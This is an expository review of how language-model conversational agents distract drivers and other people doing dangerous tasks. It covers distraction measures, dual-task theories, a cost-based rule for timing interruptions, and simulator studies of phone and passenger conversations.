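# How conversational agents should behave when the user's attention is needed for a dangerous task

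## What the problem is and how distraction is measured

A conversational agent is software that talks with its user. Agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are now available in cars, so people talk with them during a dangerous task, driving. Suppose a driver in heavy traffic asks one for a nearby Thai restaurant. The agent finds three and starts to describe the food, prices and parking at each. Twenty seconds later, it is still describing the second restaurant when a car cuts in from the next lane. The driver, who is comparing menus, brakes late and hits the car.

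The restaurant answer was accurate, but it did attention harm, which comes from when an agent speaks and for how long. Content harm comes from what an agent says, such as directions that send a driver the wrong way down a one-way street. A reviewer can usually spot content harm in a transcript. Attention harm barely shows there because it depends on traffic, which a transcript doesn't record, and the same twenty seconds of talk would do no damage at a red light. Fixing a content problem means changing the words, while fixing an attention problem means having the agent say less, say it later or say nothing.

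Distraction is also dangerous when a pilot is on final approach or a surgeon is clamping an artery. But researchers have mostly measured it in drivers, and much of the vocabulary comes from road safety.

### Eyes, hands and mind

The dangerous activity that needs the user's attention is the primary task. Anything else the user does at the same time, including talking to the agent, is a secondary task. For driving, *Road vehicles* (2016), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), counts only the "momentary real-time control of the vehicle" as the primary task. Talking on the phone and entering a destination in the navigation system are both secondary tasks. A task can help with the trip and still be secondary, so discussing the route with an agent is a secondary task, just as discussing dinner is.

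Definitions differ on which tasks are primary and which are secondary. In a draft of its distraction guidelines, NHTSA (2012), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted working the heater as part of the primary driving task. Under ISO's wording, it would be secondary. The boundary is even harder to identify in an operating theatre, since a surgeon who asks an agent for the patient's blood pressure is asking about the operation itself.

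The regulator's final guidelines (NHTSA, 2013) sort distraction into three kinds. Visual distraction takes the eyes off the road, manual distraction takes a hand off the wheel, and cognitive distraction takes the mind off driving. Strayer, Watson and Drews (2011) stress in *Cognitive Distraction While Multitasking in the Automobile* that these can occur independently, so an activity may involve one, two or all three. Typing a restaurant's name into a touchscreen, for example, involves all three.

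Making a request aloud removes most of the looking and reaching. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that drivers using voice look away from the road for less time in total and in shorter glances than drivers using screens and buttons. Some remains, since drivers in the paper's own road test of Google's Gemini Live had to tap the screen twice before they could talk to the agent.

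The third kind of distraction remains when a task is switched to voice, and ISO's account of attention suggests why. Some of the resources a task uses are tied to particular parts of the body, such as the eyes, hands or vocal cords, and people can often do two tasks at once if the tasks need different parts. Planning, making decisions, holding things in working memory and coping with the unexpected instead draw on what ISO calls cognitive control, a single resource with strongly limited capacity that is not tied to any one sense. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on cognitive control. Comparing restaurants uses cognitive control, and so does working out whether the car in the next lane is about to move over. Hearing the restaurants read aloud frees the driver's eyes, but the driver still has to compare them. This account fits an earlier study by Monk's group, in which a voice-based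 mode lowered visual demand but did not consistently lower cognitive load.

The driver risks losing situation awareness, which means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is about to happen. Endsley, in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, names attention and working memory as critical limits on how well people acquire and interpret the information they need for it. Because of these limits, people can look straight at a hazard and still be unprepared for it. The driver in the restaurant example may well have seen the other car drifting towards her, but she had not worked out that it was coming over.

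The duration of a secondary task also matters. Strayer and colleagues point out that drivers often start one when driving seems easy, for instance while stopped at a light. This is a reasonable precaution for a short task such as changing the radio station, which takes about five seconds, because the road will probably look much the same when the task ends. But a phone conversation can last several minutes, and by then the conditions that made it seem safe to start may have changed.

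### What a language model changes

Older voice systems left little room for this because, as Monk and colleagues describe them, they handled single exchanges built around commands. A driver said "call home", the system placed the call, and the exchange ended.

A language-model agent will discuss any topic, so nobody can know in advance how much thought a conversation will take. NHTSA similarly observed that a casual phone conversation may distract a driver little or not at all, while a serious debate can distract a great deal. The agent also keeps track of context over many turns, so an exchange lasts minutes instead of seconds and the driver has to keep track too. Its answers can also be long. A language model can talk about parking for a minute, whereas an older system gave little more than a confirmation.

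The agent may also start talking without being asked (proactive speech). This takes away the one precaution that drivers reliably have, which is choosing when to begin. NHTSA's guidelines rest partly on the principles that the driver, not the device, should control the pace of an interaction and that any task should be interruptible at any time. An agent that speaks up during a merge violates the first principle even if it stops as soon as the driver tells it to. However, NHTSA wrote those guidelines for screens and buttons and left voice to a third set, which it had still not published when Monk and colleagues wrote in January 2026. Consumers Union, a consumer organisation, warned in its comments on the draft guidelines that if carmakers moved messaging and social media from the screen to the loudspeaker, drivers could face a continuous stream of audio that was itself very distracting.

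NHTSA noted that a poor speech recogniser can frustrate and highly distract a driver. Newer agents, which use language models, tolerate pauses and accept corrections, so a driver should spend less effort on being understood. But they also allow longer and freer conversation, which can distract the driver. Experiments must determine which effect is larger, and they rely on a handful of measures.

### The detection response task

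Researchers can't observe cognitive load directly, so they infer it from how well a driver performs a small extra task. The standard one is the detection response task (DRT), which ISO specifies. In the version that Monk and colleagues used, the driver wears a small vibrating device on the collarbone and a button on one finger, and presses the button whenever she feels a vibration. Other versions use a small red light, either on a stalk attached to the head or in the driver's forward view.

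Each buzz lasts at most one second and stops when the driver presses. The next begins 3 to 5 seconds after the last one began, with the interval varied at random so the driver can't press to a rhythm. A press counts as a hit if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the buzz starts. Anything faster is too quick to be a reaction to the buzz. If the driver presses later or not at all, the buzz counts as a miss. The logic is that noticing a faint buzz takes a little spare attention, so as a conversation uses up attention, the driver presses later or not at all. Researchers compare the results with a baseline in which the same person drives and does the DRT with no secondary task.

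This yields two figures, response time and miss rate, which can lead to different conclusions because response time is measured only for hits. If two drivers each feel a hundred buzzes, one might catch 95 and the other 55, with both averaging 0.8 seconds on the ones they catch. They would look equally attentive by response time, because the average leaves out the moments when the second driver had no attention to spare. Monk and colleagues, following ISO, treat response time as insufficient on its own once drivers miss more than a fifth of the buzzes. Drivers in every condition of their study missed more than that, and even those who did nothing except follow a map on the screen missed 29 percent. With misses that common, miss rate deserves more weight than response time.

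ISO cautions that DRT results have no direct relationship to crash risk. It gives the example of a driver who watches a pedestrian for several seconds, which takes very little thought but is very dangerous. Monk and colleagues, citing Biondi, report that the DRT can separate very easy tasks from very hard ones but has trouble distinguishing between tasks of moderate difficulty. This weakness matters more for conversation, because most conversation is moderately difficult. If a study finds no difference on the DRT between two kinds of conversation, that is weak evidence that they are equally demanding.

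The DRT's timing is also a problem, perhaps the most serious one for deciding when an agent should keep quiet. It buzzes about once every four seconds, so a thirty-second exchange produces seven or eight readings, and a car can cut in between two of them. The DRT therefore gives the average load of a task but cannot show whether the agent was talking at the wrong moment.

In principle, the method can be used well beyond driving, and ISO describes a version done at a desk with no driving involved. The obstacle is that people respond by pressing a button. ISO advises caution with any secondary task that needs a hand movement at least once a second, because the task and the button presses then compete for the person's hands as well as their attention. Surgeons and machine operators have the same conflict with their primary task, and would probably need some other way to respond.

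### Glances, steering and self-ratings

Eyes are easier to measure than minds. A camera or an eye tracker records every glance away from the road, and NHTSA sets out what counts as acceptable. Twenty-four people perform a task in a driving simulator while following another car at 50 miles per hour. The task passes only if at least 21 of them meet each of three conditions:

- their glances away from the road average 2 seconds or less;
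- no more than 15 percent of those glances last longer than 2 seconds;
- the glances add up to 12 seconds or less.

At that speed a car covers about 45 metres in 2 seconds.

The first condition uses the mean glance duration. The mean can be low even when one glance is very long, if the many others are short, which is why the second condition exists. The mean also doesn't measure whether a driver who is facing the road is paying attention to it, so the driver in the restaurant example could have kept her eyes forward throughout and passed with a perfect score.

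The sum in the third condition is total eyes-off-road time, and the regulator and the industry disagree on its limit. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, the carmakers' trade group, allows 20 seconds. Both limits are based on the principle that no secondary task should distract a driver more than tuning a radio by hand, which society has long tolerated. Both also use the 85th percentile, the figure that 85 percent of drivers stay within. The limits differ because the Alliance had no direct measurements of the total and estimated it from two separate studies. It multiplied the 85th percentile for the length of one glance from one 1980s study (1.9 seconds, rounded up to 2) by the 85th percentile for the number of glances from another (9.4, rounded up to 10) to get 20.

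NHTSA objected that this overstates the total. A driver who takes unusually long glances probably needs fewer of them, and hardly anyone takes ten glances that are all unusually long. NHTSA reworked the old data by multiplying a high value for one quantity by an average value for the other, and got estimates of 10.3, 13.5 and 13.1 seconds, averaging 12.3. It also measured the total directly. Ninety people tuned the radio of a Toyota Prius in a simulator, and the 85th percentile on their first attempts was 11.97 seconds. On a test track, with 43 other drivers and several cars, it was 12.1 seconds.

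NHTSA's statistical argument is stronger than the carmakers'. The carmakers also objected that nobody had shown tasks longer than 12 seconds to be less safe, and this objection is harder to dismiss. NHTSA replied that risk rises the longer drivers look away, which may well be true but does not explain why the limit should be 12 seconds. The figure is based on what people tolerate from radios, so it is a poor guide to where danger begins, and it has no obvious counterpart in a cockpit or an operating theatre.

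Total glance time has another flaw for voice agents because it grows with the length of the conversation, even when the driver glances safely. Someone who repeatedly glances at the screen for 0.6 seconds and then watches the road for 10 will pass the 12-second mark after about three and a half minutes. In the study by Monk and colleagues, drivers who only followed the map for five minutes averaged a total of 16.5 seconds. They suggest also measuring how long drivers watch the road between glances, since earlier research had found that 6 seconds is enough to rebuild situation awareness. This is sensible, but 6 seconds of looking at the road will rebuild less awareness if the driver is listening to a list of restaurants.

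Many experiments also record lane keeping, which is how steadily the driver holds the car in its lane. NHTSA considered using it as a test but decided against it because it has no established link to crash risk. A driver can hold a lane well and still react late to the car in front. Richard Young, a professor who sent the agency his own analyses, reported that a driver's ability to detect events accounted for about a third of the variation in driving performance, independently of lane keeping, speed or time spent looking away. If he is right, a study that measures only steering and glances leaves out much of what a conversation might impair.

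Finally, researchers ask drivers to rate their own workload, using questionnaires that score a task for qualities such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration. Questionnaires are cheap and work in any setting, but they miss load that people do not notice in themselves. Monk and colleagues found that ratings broadly agreed with their other measures, and this was true for the hardest task. But when drivers rated the statement that a task took a lot of mental effort, the median answer was 1 out of 5 both for hands-free phone calls and for following the map, even though they missed 43 percent of the buzzes during the calls and 29 percent with the map alone. An agent that relied on its user to report being overloaded would therefore often get no report.

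## Theory: why talk competes with watching, and when speaking is worth its cost

Psychologists have three main theories of why people struggle to do two things at once. The theories make different predictions about which kinds of talk harm a driver's performance and which parts of driving suffer. An agent's designer who knows roughly how much harm talk does must still decide whether a given message is worth it. Most of the thinking on that decision comes from research on office computers.

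### One choice at a time

The simplest theory is that the mind can choose only one response at a time. It is based on a laboratory effect called the psychological refractory period. A person hears a tone and sees a light, and has to respond to each as quickly as possible. If the light comes soon after the tone, the person responds to the light more slowly, and the shorter the gap, the slower the response.

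Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, explains this by dividing each task into three stages: perceiving the signal, choosing a response and carrying it out. Two tasks can overlap in the first and last stages, but only one at a time can be in the middle stage, so the other has to wait. Pashler argues that this bottleneck probably also applies to recalling something from memory.

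Suppose an agent asks a driver which of two restaurants she prefers, and choosing takes her 300 milliseconds. If she notices brake lights ahead when she is 100 milliseconds into that choice, she can't decide to brake until she has chosen a restaurant. She brakes 200 milliseconds late, and at 50 miles per hour her car travels about 4.5 metres in that time.

Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006), in *Central interference in driving*, found this pattern in a simulator. Drivers reported how many times a light or sound had occurred, and braked when the car ahead showed its brake lights. The closer together the two signals came, the later the drivers braked, even though they had practised braking for years. Hibberd, Jamson and Carsten (2012), in *The existence and impact of the Psychological Refractory Period effect*, ran a similar test with 48 drivers. Drivers took 1,096 milliseconds to brake when the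 in-car signal and the brake lights came on together, 174 milliseconds longer than when the in-car signal came 350 milliseconds earlier. At 70 miles per hour, that adds about 5.5 metres to the stopping distance. Gaps longer than 350 milliseconds made little further difference.

A delay that disappears after a third of a second can still matter, because a conversation involves many choices. A driver discussing dinner repeatedly recalls, compares and picks words, so there is a fair chance that she is in the middle of a choice when the car ahead brakes. Silent thought seems to interfere too, so a driver who has stopped talking but is still weighing up restaurants may still be slow to respond. In some informal studies that Pashler describes, repeatedly subtracting seven in one's head interfered dramatically with tasks that required choosing a response, and less with simply watching for a signal.

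Pashler suggests that people seem to drive and think at once without trouble because driving may often consist of watching for certain events, such as pedestrians, and this watching doesn't need the bottleneck. When the driver spots one, she drops her train of thought, and he adds that it may be critical for her to do so quickly and completely. A direct question from an agent probably makes that harder, because she is holding a half-formed answer she feels she ought to give.

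### Separate resources for eyes and ears

Multiple resource theory replaces the single queue with several separate supplies of mental resources. Two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same supply. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, distinguishes the supplies along four dimensions:

- stage: perceiving and thinking, or acting;
- code: spatial or verbal;
- sense: sight or hearing;
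- type of vision: focal vision, which reads text and recognises objects, or ambient vision, which picks up movement and orientation across the whole visual field.

He also gives a formula for how badly two tasks will interfere. Each task scores 0 for demand if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The total is the sum of the two scores plus one point for each dimension on which the tasks compete, so it runs from 0 to 8. Suppose a driver in heavy traffic (2) wants a list of restaurants (1). Reading the list on a screen competes with driving on three dimensions, because both need perception, sight and focal vision, and the total is 6. Hearing the list competes only on perception, and the total is 4. These scores are illustrative, but the theory predicts that voice will interfere with driving less than a screen will. It also predicts that the topic matters, since describing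 a route uses spatial resources that driving needs.

Wickens reports a driving-simulator test of a slightly modified formula, with three levels of road difficulty and three ways of presenting an in-car task. The formula accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how much the task impaired responses to hazards, though across only nine conditions, and it predicted lane keeping badly. Wickens thinks this was partly because drivers steer with ambient vision, which that version left out, and partly because they protected their steering at the expense of other things. He also stresses that the formula ranks designs against each other but cannot show that any of them is acceptable, so a design that scores 4 is better than one that scores 6 but might still be dangerous.

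Other evidence for the theory is mixed. Hibberd and colleagues found that drivers braked sooner after an in-car task they heard than after one they saw, and sooner after one they answered aloud than after one they answered by hand. When the task came close to the need to brake, the added delay was 96 milliseconds for tasks that drivers heard and answered aloud, against 291 for tasks they saw and answered by hand. These figures favor voice agents, but each group had only about eight drivers, and the timing effect did not differ reliably between kinds of task in the statistical test.

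Iqbal, Ju and Horvitz (2010), in *Cars, Calls, and Cognition*, found that answering questions disrupted driving more than giving directions did, which the theory did not predict. Eighteen people drove a simulator during hands-free calls in which they listened to a news item, answered questions such as when they had last had their car's oil changed, or gave directions. The researchers expected giving directions to disrupt driving most because it is spatial. When drivers were giving equal weight to driving and talking and something unexpected happened on the road, the questions led to about one collision per minute of talk, and the other two kinds of call led to none. These rates are based on few events, with only 53 collisions in 1,458 calls. The bottleneck theory explains the result somewhat better, because remembering an oil change is the kind of recall that Pashler thinks blocks other choices.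 But giving directions also requires recall. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that a driver can break directions into pieces and watch the road between them, whereas remembering a single fact is harder to split up.

Wickens also notes that people do not always divide their attention sensibly. A sound can pull it away from a more important visual task, which he calls auditory preemption, and any agent that speaks first could cause this.

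### Practised and unpractised responses

The third theory is the cognitive control hypothesis, set out by Engström, Markkula, Victor and colleagues (2017) in *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*. According to this hypothesis, cognitive load impairs the parts of driving that rely on cognitive control but not the automatic ones. A response becomes automatic through practice, but only if the same signal consistently calls for the same response. Braking can become automatic when an object grows rapidly in the driver's view (looming), because looming nearly always calls for braking. It can't become automatic in response to brake lights, because drivers often see them and carry on.

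Engström, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses*, used this distinction to explain a puzzle. Experiments in which a car ahead brakes had found that mental load delays drivers by anything from 50 to 1,500 milliseconds. Most of the variation turned out to depend on headway, the time gap between the two cars when the first one brakes. Across ten conditions from earlier studies, the best-fitting lines, in milliseconds with headway in seconds, were:

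- without load: response time = 445 × headway + 286
- with load: response time = 882 × headway − 112

At a headway of 1 second, the lines give 731 milliseconds without load and 770 with it, so load delays the driver by only 39 milliseconds. At 3 seconds they give 1,621 and 2,534, a delay of 913. The proposed reason is that an attentive driver can respond to the brake lights, while a driver who is busy talking waits until the car ahead looms. Looming begins almost at once when the cars are close together, so waiting for it adds little delay, but it begins late when they are far apart.

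The paper turns this into a simulation in which evidence for braking, A, builds up until it reaches 1 and the driver brakes:

dA/dt = w_L × L(t) + w_b × b + c + noise

L(t) is how fast the car ahead is expanding in the driver's view, b is 1 once the brake lights are on, and each w is the strength of the response to that signal. The term c is the help from cognitive control, which is zero when another task is using that control. In the best fit, w_L was 174, w_b was −0.1 and c was 0.41 without load, so the brake lights alone never made the simulated driver brake. The simulation reproduced the growing gap between the two lines, but it was fitted to the same data, so this shows only that the explanation could work.

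If the explanation is right, laboratory studies exaggerate how much conversation delays emergency braking, because drivers in these studies expect the car ahead to brake and watch for its lights. On a real road the braking is usually unexpected, so even an attentive driver reacts mainly to looming. Engström and colleagues knew of no study with realistic stimuli in which cognitive load had slowed braking for an object that loomed unexpectedly. The hypothesis also makes results from the detection response task harder to interpret, because load should impair unpractised responses such as pressing a button at a buzz. One study they cite found that load slowed the button presses but not reactions to pedestrians who suddenly appeared.

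This is only partly reassuring, because good drivers avoid most emergencies by anticipating them. In another study that Engström and colleagues describe, a road sign warned drivers of an obstacle hidden behind a bend. Load slowed their responses only when the sign was there, so the loaded drivers had lost some of the benefit of the warning. Likewise, the driver in the restaurant example could still brake automatically once the car was in front of her, but she had not anticipated its move.

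Routine skills can also stop being automatic when conditions change. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* recounts that load impaired lane keeping once researchers added gusts of wind that made the car's movements unpredictable. The same should apply to a pilot in turbulence or a surgeon who meets unexpected bleeding. However, researchers can explain any null result by declaring the task automatic afterwards. *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior* comes close to this in explaining why a second task did not affect pilots in a simulated flight. Engström and colleagues answer the charge of circularity by saying that researchers can judge in advance how much practice a person has had and how consistent the signals are. That is a fair answer if researchers actually do so before they see the results.

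The theories differ most clearly over what happens when the car ahead brakes hard without warning. If the driver is choosing an answer at that moment, a strict bottleneck theory predicts that she will brake late, however practised she is. Multiple resource theory predicts a delay that depends on what she is talking about and how demanding the road is. The cognitive control hypothesis predicts that she will brake on time. The evidence on looming favours the cognitive control hypothesis, although Pashler's version of the bottleneck theory makes nearly the same prediction, because it lets her abandon a thought when something looms. The theories agree more that talking interferes with slower tasks that require judgement and planning, such as joining a motorway. An agent should talk least during those tasks, rather than rely on the driver's reflexes.

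### Why answering costs more than listening

A listener can get by with a rough interpretation and revise it later, but a speaker has to settle on one message, find the words, order them and check them as they come out, all in the short time conversation allows. Rann and Almor (2022), in *Effects of verbal tasks on driving simulator performance*, measured the difference moment by moment. Students used a steering wheel to keep a blue cylinder lined up with a moving yellow one. About every 20 seconds they heard someone give a name, job and employer, and in some blocks they had to greet the person and repeat the details. Their tracking got worse as they prepared and began to speak, then steadily improved as they continued.

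The effect was small. Listening and responding did not differ reliably when averaged over whole four-minute blocks, and the difference appeared only when the researchers examined the first two and a half seconds of each stretch of listening or speaking. Following a cylinder is also very different from driving in traffic. But repeating "accountant at Bank of America" takes almost no thought, so answering a real question probably distracts more.

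So a question from an agent usually distracts the user more than a statement of the same length, and the distraction may peak before the user starts to answer. An agent that ends each answer by asking whether to book a table adds this distraction every time. Listening can also distract. In the study by Iqbal and colleagues, drivers who were concentrating on the call missed more signposted turns while listening to news than during the other two kinds of call.

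### Returning to the task, and having too little to do

After an interruption, the user has to resume what she was doing. Altmann and Trafton's theory of memory for goals (2002) explains why this sometimes fails. Each goal has a level of activation in memory, and the most active one directs behaviour. A goal loses activation while the person attends to something else, and to return to it she has to make it more active than her other goals again. This is easier if she had time to rehearse the goal before turning away, or if something in her surroundings reminds her of it.

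A driver keeps steering when the agent speaks, but she can forget a smaller intention, such as checking her blind spot before changing lanes. The ticking indicator reminds her of the lane change, but nothing reminds her that she hasn't looked. A pilot interrupted halfway through a checklist faces the same risk. A short tone before the agent speaks might help by giving the user time to note where she is in the task. However, the theory grew out of experiments with puzzles, which don't change during an interruption. Traffic keeps moving, so even a driver who remembers that she was moving into a gap may find that it has closed.

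Complete silence can also be dangerous, because a person with too little to do stops noticing things. In a presentation on lane keeping, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2017) explained that drowsy drivers miss small drifts and then need large steering movements to correct them, whereas drivers under mental load make more small corrections. *Low Cognitive Load and Reduced Arousal Impede Practice Effects on Executive Functioning* reports that after monotonous simulated drives, people gained less from practice on tests of thinking and decision-making. Some conversation might therefore help a driver on an empty motorway at night, and researchers have begun to test this with language-model agents. Steadier steering would be weak evidence that the conversation had helped. *Cognitive load in cyclists while navigating in traffic* notes in its review of research on drivers that load can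 improve lane keeping while also delaying braking and making hazards harder to detect.

### Four ways to interrupt

Daniel McFarlane, who studied interruptions for the US Navy, distinguished four ways for a computer to deliver one. Take an agent with news of a slow puncture:

- Immediate: it speaks at once, whatever the driver is doing.
- Negotiated: it sounds a chime, and the driver decides when to hear the message.
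- Mediated: other software, such as a workload manager, judges how busy the driver is and releases the message when she seems free.
- Scheduled: it speaks at times fixed in advance, such as every fifteen minutes.

In McFarlane's experiments with a computer game, people who had to handle interruptions immediately were prompt but made more mistakes. Those who could negotiate when to handle them performed well overall but were slow to respond. Negotiation keeps the driver in control of the pace, as NHTSA's principles require, and drivers use that control. In the study by Iqbal and colleagues, they took an average of 2.5 seconds to accept a call while driving, compared with 1.5 seconds when not driving, and took longer on harder roads. They still had more collisions during calls than without them, so choosing when to start did not make the calls safe. The chime also interrupts the driver, and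 deciding whether to respond takes attention.

Scheduling suits work with a predictable rhythm, such as running a machine that pauses between batches, but traffic is unpredictable. Mediation requires the least effort from the driver but is the hardest to implement, because the software has to detect when she is busy.

### Weighing value against cost

Eric Horvitz, who co-wrote the study of phone calls, had earlier used calculation to mediate interruptions. In 1999, he and his colleagues published work on software that decided when to tell an office worker about a new email. The software estimated the probability that she was in each of several states of attention, multiplied each probability by the harm of interrupting her in that state, and added the results. It alerted her if the total was less than the harm of letting her read the message later.

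Horvitz later studied a simpler policy called bounded deferral. The software holds a message while the user is busy and delivers it when she becomes free or when a time limit runs out, whichever comes first. Urgent messages get short limits. This works in an office, where the worst result of a badly timed alert is usually annoyance. In a car, the limit might run out while the driver is merging, and the agent would speak anyway. A safer version would decide again when the limit runs out whether to deliver the message, keep holding it, or drop it.

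The same reasoning gives a rule for a conversational agent. It can speak now, speak later or stay silent, and it should choose whichever has the highest value minus expected cost. Let p be the chance that the message will coincide with a demanding moment. Then:

expected cost = p × C_high + (1 − p) × C_low

C_high is the cost of speaking in a demanding moment and C_low the cost of speaking in an easy one. For illustration, let C_high be 20 and C_low be 1. The driver is approaching a junction, so p is 0.3 now, but it will fall to 0.05 in 20 seconds. Speaking now has an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7. Speaking in 20 seconds costs 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95. Silence scores zero. With equally illustrative values for three messages, the rule gives:

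| Message | Speak now | Speak in 20 seconds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant answer | 5 − 6.7 = −1.7 | 4.5 − 1.95 = 2.55 | Wait |
| Tyre warning | 30 − 6.7 = 23.3 | 15 − 1.95 = 13.05 | Speak now |
| Chatty follow-up question | 0.5 − 6.7 = −6.2 | 0.5 − 1.95 = −1.45 | Stay silent |

Waiting slightly reduces the value of the restaurant answer and halves the value of the tyre warning. The agent should never ask the follow-up question, because even in a moment that is certain to be easy, its value (0.5) would be less than the harm from distraction (1).

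Value here means what the message adds to what the user already knows. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) designed an agent for passengers in a self-driving car. For each of six situations, they decided in advance whether the agent would speak at once, speak 20 seconds later or stay silent. They considered how much the passenger could already see from the road and whether the information would still be useful later. A passenger who is watching a pedestrian cross gains little from hearing why the car has stopped.

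### Where the rule can go wrong

The rule's results depend heavily on the costs. If C_high is 200 instead of 20, the cost of speaking now is 60.7 and the cost of speaking later is 10.95. The restaurant answer is then never worth giving, and even the tyre warning should wait. That conclusion may be wrong, because anyone who raises C_high to reflect the chance of a crash should also raise the value of a warning that might prevent one, since costs and values must be in the same units.

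Someone also has to choose the numbers. An office worker can decide for herself how much an interruption matters, since it mostly affects her. Interrupting a driver also endangers everyone else on the road, and when a surgeon is interrupted, nearly all the risk falls on the patient. Users are also poor judges because, like the drivers in the study by Monk and colleagues, they often don't notice the load they are under. The company that makes the agent knows more but may profit from longer conversations. If it values the follow-up question at 3 instead of 0.5, the agent will ask it 20 seconds later. So there is a good case for having someone other than the user or the company set a minimum for C_high, and for counting only a message's value to the user.

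Overestimating p and underestimating it do unequal harm, and which is worse depends on the message. With the restaurant answer, the agent will speak now if it estimates p at below about 0.08. If it does so when p is really 0.3, it gets −1.7 instead of the 2.55 it would have got by waiting, a loss of 4.25. If it waits when p is only 0.05, it gets 2.55 instead of 3.05, a loss of 0.5. An agent that is unsure should therefore wait with ordinary messages. For the tyre warning, needless waiting is the worse mistake. It loses 10.25 when p is 0.3, so waiting whenever in doubt would be a bad policy for warnings.

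The rule also treats speaking as a single event, although an answer takes time. Suppose each five-second stretch of road has an independent 5 percent chance of becoming demanding. A thirty-second answer has a 26 percent chance of including at least one demanding stretch. An agent that checks p only before it starts will often be talking when the road gets difficult. It should check p again at every sentence, be ready to stop, and prefer short answers.

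A remaining objection is that a user who asks a question has already accepted the distraction of the answer. This is partly right. She chose the moment, and since drivers tend to start tasks when driving seems easy, her question is some evidence that p is low. Silence can also distract her once she has asked, because she may repeat herself or look at the screen to see what went wrong. And some questions are part of the primary task. A surgeon who asks for the patient's blood pressure needs it now, probably most of all in a demanding moment.

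But a driver who asks about restaurants has judged only the road she can see. She doesn't know how long the answer will be or what traffic will do in the meantime, and other drivers haven't agreed to the risk. When she asks, the agent should place a higher value on answering and lower its estimate of p for the first few seconds, but it should still account for the risk of distracting her. On an easy stretch, it could name one restaurant straight away and wait for her to ask about parking.

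## Laboratory and road experiments on human conversation at the wheel

Researchers tested drivers who were talking to other people long before cars had conversational agents. A caller speaking to a driver over a hands-free phone is much like an agent with no camera, because neither can see the road. Passengers can see it, so comparing them with callers shows how much seeing the road helps.

### Hands-free phone calls

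Around 2000, most laws on phone use while driving were based on the assumption that dialling and holding the phone caused the danger. In *Driven to Distraction*, Strayer and Johnston (2001) tested this with 48 students, who used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. Every 10 to 20 seconds the target flashed red or green, and they had to press a brake button if it was red. One group talked on a handheld phone about the Clinton impeachment or an Olympic bribery scandal, another did the same on a hands-free phone, and a third listened to the radio.

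While on the phone, students missed more than twice as many red lights as when they were only tracking the target, and they reacted more slowly to the ones they noticed. Hands-free phones were no better than handheld ones. Talking slowed their reactions most, but listening to the other person slowed them too. Listening to the radio or an audiobook did no measurable harm, even though the 16 students who heard the audiobook followed it closely enough to score at least 90 percent on a quiz afterwards.

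A second experiment, with 24 students, narrowed down the cause. An experimenter read out a word every three seconds over the phone. When students only had to repeat each word, their tracking got slightly worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. When they had to reply with a new word beginning with the last letter of the one they heard, their tracking clearly got worse, especially on a difficult course. So most of the interference seems to come from working out what to say.

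Driving a car differs from using a joystick, and people have had far more practice at driving, so Strayer, Drews and Johnston (2003) moved to a realistic simulator in *Cell Phone-Induced Failures of Visual Attention During Simulated Driving*. Forty students followed a car that braked 32 times in each ten-mile drive. In half the drives, they also chatted on a hands-free phone about topics they had said interested them. The call began before the drive, so nobody had to touch the phone while driving.

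| | Driving only | Driving and talking |
|---|---|---|
| Time to brake, light traffic | 928 ms | 957 ms |
| Time to brake, heavy traffic | 933 ms | 1,112 ms |
| Following distance, heavy traffic | 25.8 m | 29.3 m |
| Rear-end collisions, heavy traffic | 0 | 3 |

Across both levels of traffic, talking delayed braking with an effect size of 0.88. Effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The delay was statistically reliable only in heavy traffic, where the extra cars were in the next lane and never got in the driver's way. Drivers left a gap 3.5 metres longer when they were talking, but this did not quite make up for the delay, because a car at 55 miles per hour covers about 4.4 metres in the extra 179 milliseconds. Three collisions are too few to estimate crash risk.

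The same paper explains part of the delay. Twenty students drove past 30 billboards in a simulated suburb and then took a surprise memory test. On average, they recognised 6.8 of the 15 billboards they had passed without talking and 3.6 of the 15 they had passed while talking on the phone, an effect size of 1.1. To check whether students simply looked around less during the calls, the researchers repeated the test on 20 more students with an eye tracker. These students looked at 66 percent of the billboards when they were only driving and 62 percent when they were also talking, and they looked for about as long in both conditions. But of the billboards they had looked straight at, they recognised 50 percent from the drives without calls and 24 percent from the drives with calls, an effect size of 1.4.

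The drivers may still have seen the billboards and then forgotten them. To try to rule this out, a final experiment flashed words on a target that 30 students were tracking. Afterwards, the words emerged slowly from behind a mask of dots, and the students named each one as soon as they could read it. People do this faster with words they have recently taken in, even if they don't remember seeing them. This advantage was 138 milliseconds for words shown without a call and 76 milliseconds for words shown during one. The difference is small (0.14), but it suggests that the call reduced what the students took in as well as what they could later recall.

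Billboards have nothing to do with safe driving, so a busy driver might sensibly ignore them and still notice a pedestrian. Even so, a camera would have recorded these drivers as watching the road.

The Utah experiments used small groups of students, but the broader literature supports their findings about phones. *Does Talking on a Cell Phone, With a Passenger, or Dialing Affect Driving Performance?* (Caird and colleagues, 2018) pooled 93 studies containing 106 experiments and 4,382 drivers. Talking on a hand-held or hands-free phone slowed reactions, made drivers miss more signals and led to more collisions. These effects were moderate, while dialling had large effects on many measures. Drivers barely compensated by slowing down or dropping back.

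### What passengers do differently

Drews, Pasupathi and Strayer (2008) had drivers talk with a friend about times when their lives had been in danger. The friend was either on a hands-free phone or in the passenger seat, and the driver had to leave a simulated motorway at a particular exit. Far more drivers took the exit when the friend was in the car.

The conversations help to explain why. Passengers brought up the traffic more often than phone partners did. Gaspar, Carbonari and colleagues recount in *Characterizing the Effect of Videophone Conversations on Intersection Driving Performance* that passengers also helped drivers notice things such as exit signs. When the driving got harder, drivers with a passenger said less and both people used simpler language, though nobody had told them to. A friend on the phone couldn't tell that the driving had got harder, and carried on as before.

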